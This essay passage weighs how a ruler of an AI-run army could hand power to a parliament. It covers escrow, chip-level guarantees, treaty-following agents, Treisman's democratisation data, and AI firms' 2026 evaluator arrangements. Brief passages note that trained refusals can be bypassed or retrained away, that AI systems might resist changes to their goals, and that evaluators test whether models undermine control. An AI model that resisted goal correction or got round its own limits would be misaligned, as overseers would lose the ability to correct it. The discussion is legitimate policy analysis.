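These doubts matter more when the handover is permanent. In the earlier example, a ruler who put the worst outcome at −1,000 could accept less than a 4% chance of failure, so he would have to refuse an AI recipient he thought 95% likely to be trustworthy, although few human recipients could offer such good odds. He might more reasonably give an AI system a small job for a short time, such as guarding the data centres during the weeks when command changes hands. That would shorten the exposure to a human rival without making the system the ruler.

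### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about this choice in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

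Ball's essay version, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published but which gives only his own views, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happened across the world economy, people could lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. The general's deliberate choice is unusual by comparison, and much of the power may already have moved by the time he makes it.

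Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives an example of the resignation Ball described. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that once superintelligence arrived, he could see no outcome other than rule by an AI, he hoped a benevolent one. It was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such optimistic visions leave people little room to govern themselves.

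Company leaders took a firmer position in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reported that the statistician Will Fithian broadly agreed with Wang's post but complained that it offered no alternative and no promise that Meta would slow down.

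On 25 November Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported the opposite view at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her of a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, which people ought to use once the evidence shows that they are safer. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured giving some life-critical decisions to AI and had argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human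 oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

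Axios stood by its story. Castro notes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight of AI. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. The evidence for a consensus among some of Anthropic's staff comes from unnamed people, and Amodei's denial cannot establish what his employees think. The remarks that Mills quotes from Amodei mostly concern particular uses of AI and do not show that he wants AI to govern.

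Mowshowitz is unimpressed by all the companies. He thinks most of their leaders know people don't want AI in charge, but have no better plan and hope wiser AI systems will help them find one.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but an automated army would blur it. Intercepting a missile looks like a task, and deciding whether to go to war is plainly part of government. A case between the two would arise if the general's drones detected what may be the start of an invasion and had ninety seconds to respond. Parliament would give away part of the power to start a war if it let the system decide, but it may lose the forces before a debate can begin if it insists on a vote.

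## Devices that could bind the parties

Parliament might promise never to use the drones against the general or its own citizens, and the general might promise never to take them back. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a similar promise believable to other countries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They do not consider a ruler who wants to leave, so applying their work to a handover is an inference. Parliament would be in the position of the United States, because it is about to gain overwhelming power, and the general would be among those deciding whether to trust it. The comparison is imperfect because the general may have to live under the government whose promise he accepts.

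### Two reasons to doubt a promise

Patell and Guest describe a *power shift problem*, in which a country's behavior while others can resist it is weak evidence of what it will do once nobody can. Penalties that would hurt today may also be too small to matter later. For example, if parliament pledged a fortune just before an economic boom, losing that sum might matter little afterward.

They also describe a *type shift problem*. Most models of such promises assume that a government stays either restrained or aggressive, but governments change when new people take office or the same people change their minds. Foreign governments may expect a change for the worse, because no official has ever held power on this scale.

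We can infer that the general faces both problems. Parliament earned its good record in years when his drones could have dispersed it, and few of its present members will still be in office in twenty years.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that might make a promise more believable. They take the list from Quek (2021), who studied how governments show that they are willing to fight.

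| Signal | When the cost falls | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public vow that leaders would lose support for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | The upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible costs | Now | Recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that a third party returns |

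One of their formal models shows why the second and third kinds fail. A country knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but a foreign government does not. The country chooses a signal, and the foreign government then decides whether to start a preventive war that would reduce each side's payoff by c. Without a war, the country gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive country would gain V from using it, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

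Suppose c is 10 and V is 50. A restrained country would pay a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace saves it 10 and lets it take 50 later. It will therefore match any payment a restrained country would make, so the foreign government cannot tell from the payment which kind of country it faces. Spreading the payment over many years does not solve this, because the country pays whether or not it attacks.

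Now suppose the country binds itself to a penalty it pays only if it attacks. A restrained country never expects to pay, so it can accept a penalty of any size. If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive country has no reason to attack either. The foreign government still can't tell which kind of country it faces, but it no longer needs to. A deposit of 50 that the country loses if it attacks has the same effect.

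A penalty can also expose an aggressive country, but only if that country would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Suppose it fears that its rivals will catch up, and counts an unused advantage as a loss of 20. With a penalty of 70, it would end up at −20 whether it attacked or not, so it would prefer an immediate war, which it values at −10. Refusing the penalty would reveal that it is aggressive. Patell and Guest find no such result for sunk or instalment costs.

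The size of V, the gain from domination, reflects the power shift problem. If AI raises V from 50 to 5,000, the penalty has to be a hundred times larger.

The earlier example of a government that could tolerate a 10% risk comes from Patell and Guest's separate model of the type shift problem. They assume in that model that a country which turns aggressive will attack. But a large enough penalty would deter an aggressive country, whether it turned aggressive late or had been so all along. Changing intentions are therefore most dangerous when the penalty is too small, or when later leaders want domination more than anyone expected.

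Large penalties for breaking a promise are hard to find. American voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival country, especially if they gain from it, and other countries can do little to punish a country that dominates them. Parliament might face even less punishment for breaking its word to a former dictator, because many voters would welcome his arrest. Voters would mind if a president turned the drones on them, but by then they might have no way to punish him.

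Laws can constrain the parties somewhat. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation, and reducing the secrecy around new weapons developed with AI. They also show how easily the wording of such laws could fail. A 2014 bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by machines lasting an afternoon might have met neither condition. A parliament that inherits an automated army should check its emergency laws for the same gap.

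### Removing the option

A country could try to make an attack impossible instead of punishing it. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The country's AI systems might lack the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new kinds of weapons or breaking into foreign networks. Or they might have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, whoever gave the order.

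Both are difficult. Dangerous abilities may develop as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable because users find ways around them, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply retrain a system to stop refusing. The general could do this himself if he has kept a copy. A trained refusal would therefore restrain him less than parliament, which uses the official systems.

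A system that refuses to attack anyone can still do research that someone else uses to build weapons. Suppose parliament's system will not design attack drones but does design a light, cheap battery for ambulances. A president could put that battery in attack drones. Limits strict enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

AI systems also help to build their replacements. Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same limits. If the limits have a 99% chance of surviving each replacement, they have about an 82% chance of surviving twenty. If the chance is 95% each time, it falls to 36% after twenty.

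Even if this worked, it would be dangerous, because the systems would have to resist people who tried to change their goals, and developers need to be able to change those goals if they discover a mistake. The same technique could also preserve a bad rule indefinitely.

### Escrow and chips held abroad

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost, meaning the depositor can recover it by complying, so it has to be worth at least as much as the depositor could gain by cheating.

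If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the depositor can wait until then and attack the next day. The delay may still be useful, because it gives others time to negotiate or catch up. Patell and Guest also suggest a deposit that the owner can use without ever getting it back. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and run its work on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

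Suppose parliament keeps 40,000 of the country's 100,000 chips abroad. A president who used the drones to become dictator would lose two-fifths of the country's computing power. Chips may be a better deposit than money, because they could become more valuable as AI improves. But the president might decide that 60,000 chips were enough to rule with. The president might also build more at home until the ones abroad hardly mattered, so the deposit would have to grow with the country's total.

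He might also send drones to recover the chips. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed either the drones or the coup, so he would have to surprise parliament and the host at the same time.

The host would gain power of its own. It could threaten to cut off the country's computing over an unrelated quarrel, or try to copy the model weights. It would also have to decide whether a disputed election counted as a broken promise.

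This arrangement would bind parliament and its successors, because the chips would be theirs. To bind the general, the third party would have to hold something he still wanted after leaving, such as his pension fund. The threat of losing it is unlikely to outweigh a chance to rule again, though it might deter smaller breaches.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. An example would be a missile that cannot fire until its sensors detect an enemy attack.

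Patell and Guest think other countries would need a good deal of evidence before they relied on such weapons. They would have to confirm that the limits were real, that the owner could not remove them, and that it was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. The shields would also have to make up most of the owner's forces. If 900 of its 1,000 missiles can only defend, a neighbour still has to worry about the other 100.

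Both sides would try to deceive the sensors. An owner who wanted to attack would try to fake an enemy attack to unlock its own weapons, and an enemy would try to hide a real attack so that the owner's weapons stayed locked. During negotiations, each side might argue for a test that it secretly knew how to fool.

A limit based on location is simpler, because a missile that disables itself at the border only has to detect where it is. This suggests that parliament could use the same method to protect itself from its own army. If the drones shut down over the capital, neither the general, a staff officer nor a later president could use them to surround parliament. But the drones couldn't be used against invaders who reached the capital either, and a usurper could still seize the ports and power stations outside the protected area.

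*Permissive action links*, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals, while the military as a whole can still use the weapons. They are therefore a poor model for reassuring another country. They suit a handover better, because one danger there is a single disloyal officer, though they would not stop a president who lawfully held the codes.

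### Automatic punishment

*Automatic degradation* would damage or lock a country's own assets if the country broke its promise. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to military data centres when it detects that the country has launched a first strike. Unlike an escrow, this would not depend on a host being willing to act.

Devices that bind the parties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China denied that the step was valid. The automatic rule kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it did not settle who had the right to use it.

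A physical switch would leave less time for argument, which makes false alarms more serious. If the switch had a 2% chance each year of being set off by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty years would be about one in three. In a handover, the switch might shut down the automated forces as punishment for an armed attack on parliament. A neighbour planning an invasion could then fake a coup so that the country disarms itself.

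The switch would bind anyone who used the connected forces, including the general if he tried to return, but not someone who had built or hidden a separate force. The trigger could also cover attempts to build unrestricted systems, but inspectors would first have to discover those attempts.

Patell and Guest consider escrow, active shields and automatic degradation speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. A willing ruler might be more open to such devices, because he wants to limit what later rulers can do. Parliament may be less willing to accept a constitution enforced by machines that a departing dictator designed.

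### Rules built into chips

Some of these devices could use the chips that run AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which can examine everything that goes in or out and block work that breaks a set of rules. An owner can commit to such rules for a fixed period, during which he cannot remove them and others can verify that they are in force. If someone tries to open the case, the hardware erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

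The processor can also require an *operating licence*, a digital permit that some authority has to renew. Petrie and colleagues explain that a reliable off-switch has to work by letting the licence expire. An owner can block a stop signal, but he can't forge the renewal the chip needs to run.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is mainly about agreements between states. But it also notes that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI systems controls the country in practice. Strong hardware guarantees might therefore help keep the military under democratic control.

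Licences could give a council the power that Myerson's captains had, and that an automated army would otherwise take away. The council could dismiss the general by not renewing his licence, and the machines would then stop obeying him. How well this worked would depend on how many members had to sign each renewal. Suppose there are five members, and a usurper has an independent 10% chance of winning over each one.

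| Signatures needed | Chance that he can renew his own licence | Chance that he can block everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Three signatures look like the best compromise here, though someone who could threaten one member might well be able to threaten several.

The chips would have to be trustworthy, which is a problem if the general's engineers made them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two sides could each make a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors disagreed. They also suggest testing about one in a thousand finished devices, either to destruction or in great detail. That would give a 63% chance of catching a batch that contained 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one, and a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model.

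Even a chip working as designed cannot distinguish every harmful use from a harmless one. It cannot detect whether an owner searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them, and it may be unable to detect whether a drone is dropping packages or bombs. A soldier might also replace a drone's restricted chip with an ordinary one when a war began. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security and good methods of verification could take several years to develop.

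Rules built into chips could bind the ruler, the recipient and anyone who stole the machines, as long as they all depended on those chips. But one party might escape the rules while the others stayed bound. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly find a flaw, free its own chips, and then refuse to sign the update that would release everyone else's. If the general's engineers knew of such a flaw, parliament would be safer with chips that had no rules.

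States might also abandon such an agreement openly. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival states would prefer to keep it. In an invented example, the agreement is worth 100 to each state, victory in an AI race 150, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −100. A state that broke the agreement first and had a 75% chance of winning would expect 112.5 if there were no risk of catastrophe. A 10% risk reduces that to about 91, so the state would do better to keep the agreement. This argument is less reassuring inside one country, where a president who commanded every drone might take power with little risk of catastrophe to himself.

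### AI systems that follow an agreement

A handover agreement could also restrain the AI systems that carry out orders. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that generally obey their users but refuse to do anything that would violate a chosen treaty. The idea builds on *law-following AI*, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe as plausibly desirable. Before acting, a treaty-following agent would spend some of its computing time considering whether its goal or next step was legal.

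States could make promises to each other using AI agents that refuse orders to break an agreement. This suggests that a ruler and a parliament could do the same, with an agreement that guaranteed regular elections and the ruler's safety. If a president ordered AI-controlled drones to close the polling stations, the drones would refuse. The agreement would bind whoever was giving the orders, so the ruler would gain some protection without keeping any forces.

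But the agents would have to interpret the agreement. Suppose it lets parliament arrest the general only for crimes he commits after leaving office. A president who wanted him in prison could present forged evidence of a new plot, and the agents would have to judge whether it was real. A president might also divide an illegal plan into tasks that each looked lawful, such as moving some drones, closing a road and repairing a telephone exchange. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse.

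Patell and Guest suggest a more modest version, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. This could be a useful signal even if someone could bypass the restriction. A government could strengthen the signal by requiring a public process for changing these documents and keeping a record of who used any system without the restriction.

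### Using commitment to coerce

Devices that make promises believable can do the same for threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The scheme would work better if the criminal could guarantee to unlock the files after payment. Similarly, someone might program AI-controlled weapons to attack unless the victim met a long list of demands.

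A general who wanted protection could ask for a device that shut down the country's data centres if the government killed him. But if he could change the conditions for a shutdown, he could also threaten one unless parliament appointed his friends. Parliament would be better off giving in to any demand that harmed it less than a shutdown would, so he would still be ruling. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the conditions in advance and make sure that neither could change them alone.

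Hammond and colleagues also warn of a *commitment race*. If one side can bind itself first, the other may have to adapt, so each has a reason to hurry. Suppose the general programs the forces never to obey a government that prosecutes his officers, and on the same day parliament adopts an unchangeable rule that it must prosecute them. Both wanted a handover, but each expected the other to give way, and now neither can back down.

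Automatic commitments can also respond to something that has not happened. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. By most accounts, the version the Soviet Union built still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

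Designers must decide whether anyone should be able to cancel an automatic response. A person with that power may prevent a disaster, but a usurper can bribe or threaten that person, and others will trust the promise less. Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the areas in which AI systems may make binding commitments, and finding fair ways to renegotiate those commitments when circumstances change.

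Fixed-term commitments are one compromise. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties promise to renew them well before they expire, so that a refusal gives warning. The general and parliament might agree on rules that last five years, with renewal due after four. If parliament refused to renew, the general would no longer have the forces to make it reconsider, but he would have a year to leave the country.

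## Whether fear of others is a reason or an excuse

Devices that bind the parties help only if the general is willing to use them. He says he would hand over the automated forces if he could be sure nobody worse would end up with them, but a ruler who simply enjoyed power could say the same.

### Whether secure power removes the fear

Some people who write about AI think a ruler like the general would have little to fear. In their view, past rulers did harm mostly because their power was never safe. A king who lost his throne might be killed, so he struck at possible rivals first. He needed his subjects' labour and taxes, which gave him a reason to exploit them. He also depended on officials who told him what he wanted to hear. In 1959, for example, the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows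 and breeding stock, which ruined the region's farms.

Some people argue that a loyal superintelligence could free a ruler from all of these pressures. It would guard him, do the work and tell him the truth. He could also afford to be generous. If AI made his country's economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would give his subjects as much as the whole country used to earn. People who hold this view also expect him to become kinder over time, because he could listen to criticism without feeling threatened. They admit that a truly cruel ruler would be a catastrophe, but some would accept that risk because they think widely dispersed AI would be more dangerous.

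If they are right, the general's explanation for staying in power looks weak, because the better his machines protect him, the less he has to fear from a staff officer.

AI systems protect a ruler only while he commands them, so the security they provide gives him a reason to make other concessions but not to give up power. He can safely cut taxes or let newspapers insult him because he can reverse either decision the next day, but he can't reverse a completed handover.

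It may even give him a better reason to stay, since a ruler who is in no danger of losing the forces if he stays needs more assurance before he gives them up. His subjects might live very well under him, but they would have no protection if he changed his mind.

There is also reason to doubt that the ruler would be generous. Leopold II was king of Belgium, where a parliament and a constitution limited his power. From 1885 to 1908 he also controlled the Congo personally, and his agents there forced people to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted or collected too little. The Congolese posed little threat to him, so fear of them doesn't explain why he treated them so much worse than the Belgians.

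Leopold wanted the money from the rubber, but a ruler whose machines did all the work would not need to take money from anyone. He might still want land, admiration or converts to his religion. He would also decide how frank his AI adviser should be, and many rulers have preferred advisers who agreed with them. If he had to compete with other states, anything he spent on his subjects would leave less for defence. No one has ever held power as secure as this, so both sides are guessing how it would change a person.

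### How often rulers have shared power on purpose

"Someone worse would take over" is a convenient claim for a ruler, because nobody can check it while he stays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of rulers in the general's position are willing to share power. If all the willing rulers and half of the unwilling ones make this claim, only about 18% of those who make it are willing. If the rest of the unwilling rulers learn to make it too, the figure falls to 10%, and the claim no longer helps listeners tell who is willing.

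*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) provides some historical evidence about what rulers have wanted. Treisman examined how often democracy arrived because a ruler chose it. He began with 316 episodes since 1800 that count as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions, and dropped 46 in which he could identify no democratic reform. For each of the remaining 270, he wrote a summary from histories, newspapers, memoirs and diaries, then rated on a five-point scale how confident he was that each possible explanation fitted. He counted a ruler's action as a mistake if another feasible option would have served the ruler's aims better, which usually meant making the regime more likely to survive.

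| How democracy arrived | Average share of episodes | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler chose it, without an important earlier mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| The ruler fell despite making no clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| The ruler made at least one mistake that contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Louis-Philippe of France is one of the rulers who blundered. During the riots of February 1848, his new prime minister begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%, according to *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's essay in Asterisk explaining his findings to general readers. The king refused, and soon had to flee to England in disguise. Others called elections they wrongly expected to win or, like General Galtieri of Argentina, started a war and lost it.

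These figures suggest that few rulers have been willing to share power, and the 23% may be an overestimate. Treisman counted a case as deliberate if the ruler was still in office when the reforms were announced and had made no clear mistake. Some of those rulers were responding to foreign occupation or international pressure.

On the other hand, some of the cases counted as mistakes involved willing rulers. Franco's circle in Spain entrusted the regime's future to Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez, who then dismantled it. Treisman classifies this as a mistake by the old elite, although the two men chose democracy deliberately. Choosing a successor who turned out to favour democracy, or to be unexpectedly weak in resisting it, contributed to about 8% of the episodes.

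A more serious limitation for judging the general is that the study covers only cases in which democracy arrived. It leaves out any ruler who wanted to share power but was too frightened to try, so it can't show how common such rulers are.

The classifications also depend heavily on Treisman's own judgement. A research assistant who reclassified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources agreed with him on 13. Some colleagues objected that calling a puzzling action irrational is too easy an explanation. Treisman replies in Asterisk that this explanation takes more work, because he must establish what the best choice would have been and then find evidence of what the ruler was thinking.

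In a separate article, Treisman finds that reformist autocrats tend either to democratise or to lose power fairly quickly, so long-serving rulers are rarely reformers. This gives reason to doubt a general who has been in command for twenty years. But it also gives his fear some support, since a reformer who doesn't democratise soon may be overthrown.

Fear of other people can also push a ruler to share power. Treisman regards South Africa as the clearest case of an elite that gave people the vote to prevent a revolution. Other rulers shared power because they needed citizens to fight a war, or because they were stuck in a long struggle that neither side could win. An automated army would make a ruler much less dependent on his people in any of these situations, and good AI advice might save him from many of the blunders that brought down earlier autocrats. If so, democracy would depend far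 more on whether the ruler sincerely wanted it.

### Tests an outsider could apply

People have to infer the general's motives from what he does. As with the costly signals discussed earlier, an action is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere ruler would be less likely to take it than a sincere one.

A ruler could state in advance what would make him leave, using a condition anyone can check, such as two elections in which the losing party gives up office. A condition like "when the country is ready" is useless because he decides when it is met. If the two elections go well and he then asks for a third, people have good reason to doubt him. New dangers may appear, so he should also say beforehand what kind of discovery would justify a delay and who would judge it.

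Pinochet's constitution provided for a vote in 1988 on whether he should remain president. He expected to win, and was furious when he lost. According to other members of the junta, he demanded a state of emergency and they refused. The vote bound him even though he didn't want to leave, because the other commanders had enough power to enforce the result. An automated army might not have such commanders.

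A ruler who says he can't leave because nobody could verify that he had given up power should be paying for ways to verify it. Suppose the general spends two billion a year on protection from rivals and two million on the records and audits that parliament would need for a handover. That suggests he isn't trying hard to make a handover possible. A large audit budget wouldn't prove he was sincere, though, since he could hire a thousand inspectors and keep them out of the data centre they most need to see.

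He could also take reversible steps now, such as freeing political prisoners, letting parliament's engineers train on his systems, or giving parliament command of one squadron for a month while he keeps the ability to recall it. Fear of an irreversible loss is a poor excuse for refusing these steps, and a worse one the more secure he is.

Some rulers have been wrong about which steps were safe. In 1964 General Abboud of Sudan allowed students to hold political debates, hoping this would ease their discontent, and he lost power within weeks. Concessions that strengthened the opposition contributed to about 10% of the democratisations in Treisman's study. A willing ruler should mind losing power this way less than Abboud did, provided that shared rule would last, but in Sudan a coup ended it in 1969.

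Finally, the general could let others judge the dangers. If he says that a staff officer is plotting or that the neighbour is about to invade, parliament could appoint a panel to examine the evidence and publish its own estimate. The panel might be mistaken, and he would control much of the evidence it saw. But its members, unlike his advisers, would not lose their jobs when he left.

Suppose outsiders think it 10% likely that the ruler is willing to give up power, and a willing ruler is three times as likely as a pretender to pass each of the four tests. If the results are independent, passing all four raises that probability to 90%. But a pretender who knows about the tests will try to pass them. If a willing ruler is only one and a half times as likely to pass each one, the probability rises to 36%.

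Failing the easiest tests is more informative than passing them. Suppose 95% of willing rulers and 60% of pretenders would take reversible steps. If the probability that the general is willing starts at 10%, it rises to 15% if he takes them and falls to about 1% if he refuses. Even if he is insincere, the steps may do some good, because parliament would gain trained engineers and better records.

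### What AI companies promised in 2026

AI companies give a similar reason for not slowing down: if one stops alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead. The comparison with the general is weak, because the companies do not rule a country and the promises they made in 2026 were about restraint and openness, not about handing over their systems. But those promises show how hard it is to apply these tests. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, points out that the people warning about AI are also taking part in the race and have commercial interests in the rules.

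In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tried to state in advance when it would stop, promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this exception, since a company that stops while others continue may only hand them the lead. But a company that didn't want to stop would ask for the same exception and have an interest in concluding that its lead was too small.

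The revised policy relies on published risk reports, which outsiders can at least examine. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers the risk of AI automating research and development. It later updated its review, anticipating changes to the public report.

In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

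The two companies were less open in private. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

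OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The table compares this project with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
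|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| What the company can keep back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how this affects them |

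UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

The table compares Anthropic's most generous arrangement with one of OpenAI's four. Reuters reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities while it studies the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the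 company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord and doesn't mention the promise. He thinks the company appears to be retreating, though he hopes the project will lead to wider access. Outsiders who want to test a promise should keep a record of its original wording, because a company may later choose to be judged by a weaker commitment.

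OpenAI's motive for inviting evaluators is also disputed. Mowshowitz says nobody forced the company to do it, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the decision to political pressure. California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company under such pressure might invite evaluators whether or not it was sincere.

The companies do better on verification than on keeping to conditions they stated in advance. Both have let in outsiders who can publish criticism, but the teams are small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still prefers this to no arrangement. OpenAI's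 short projects are reversible, so they are weak evidence of what the company will do when an evaluator finds something expensive to fix.

Outside judgement is limited because both companies choose their own evaluators. Each company also says it can't stop alone because a competitor would take the lead and be less careful, but the announced assessments cover the companies' models and safeguards, not those claims.
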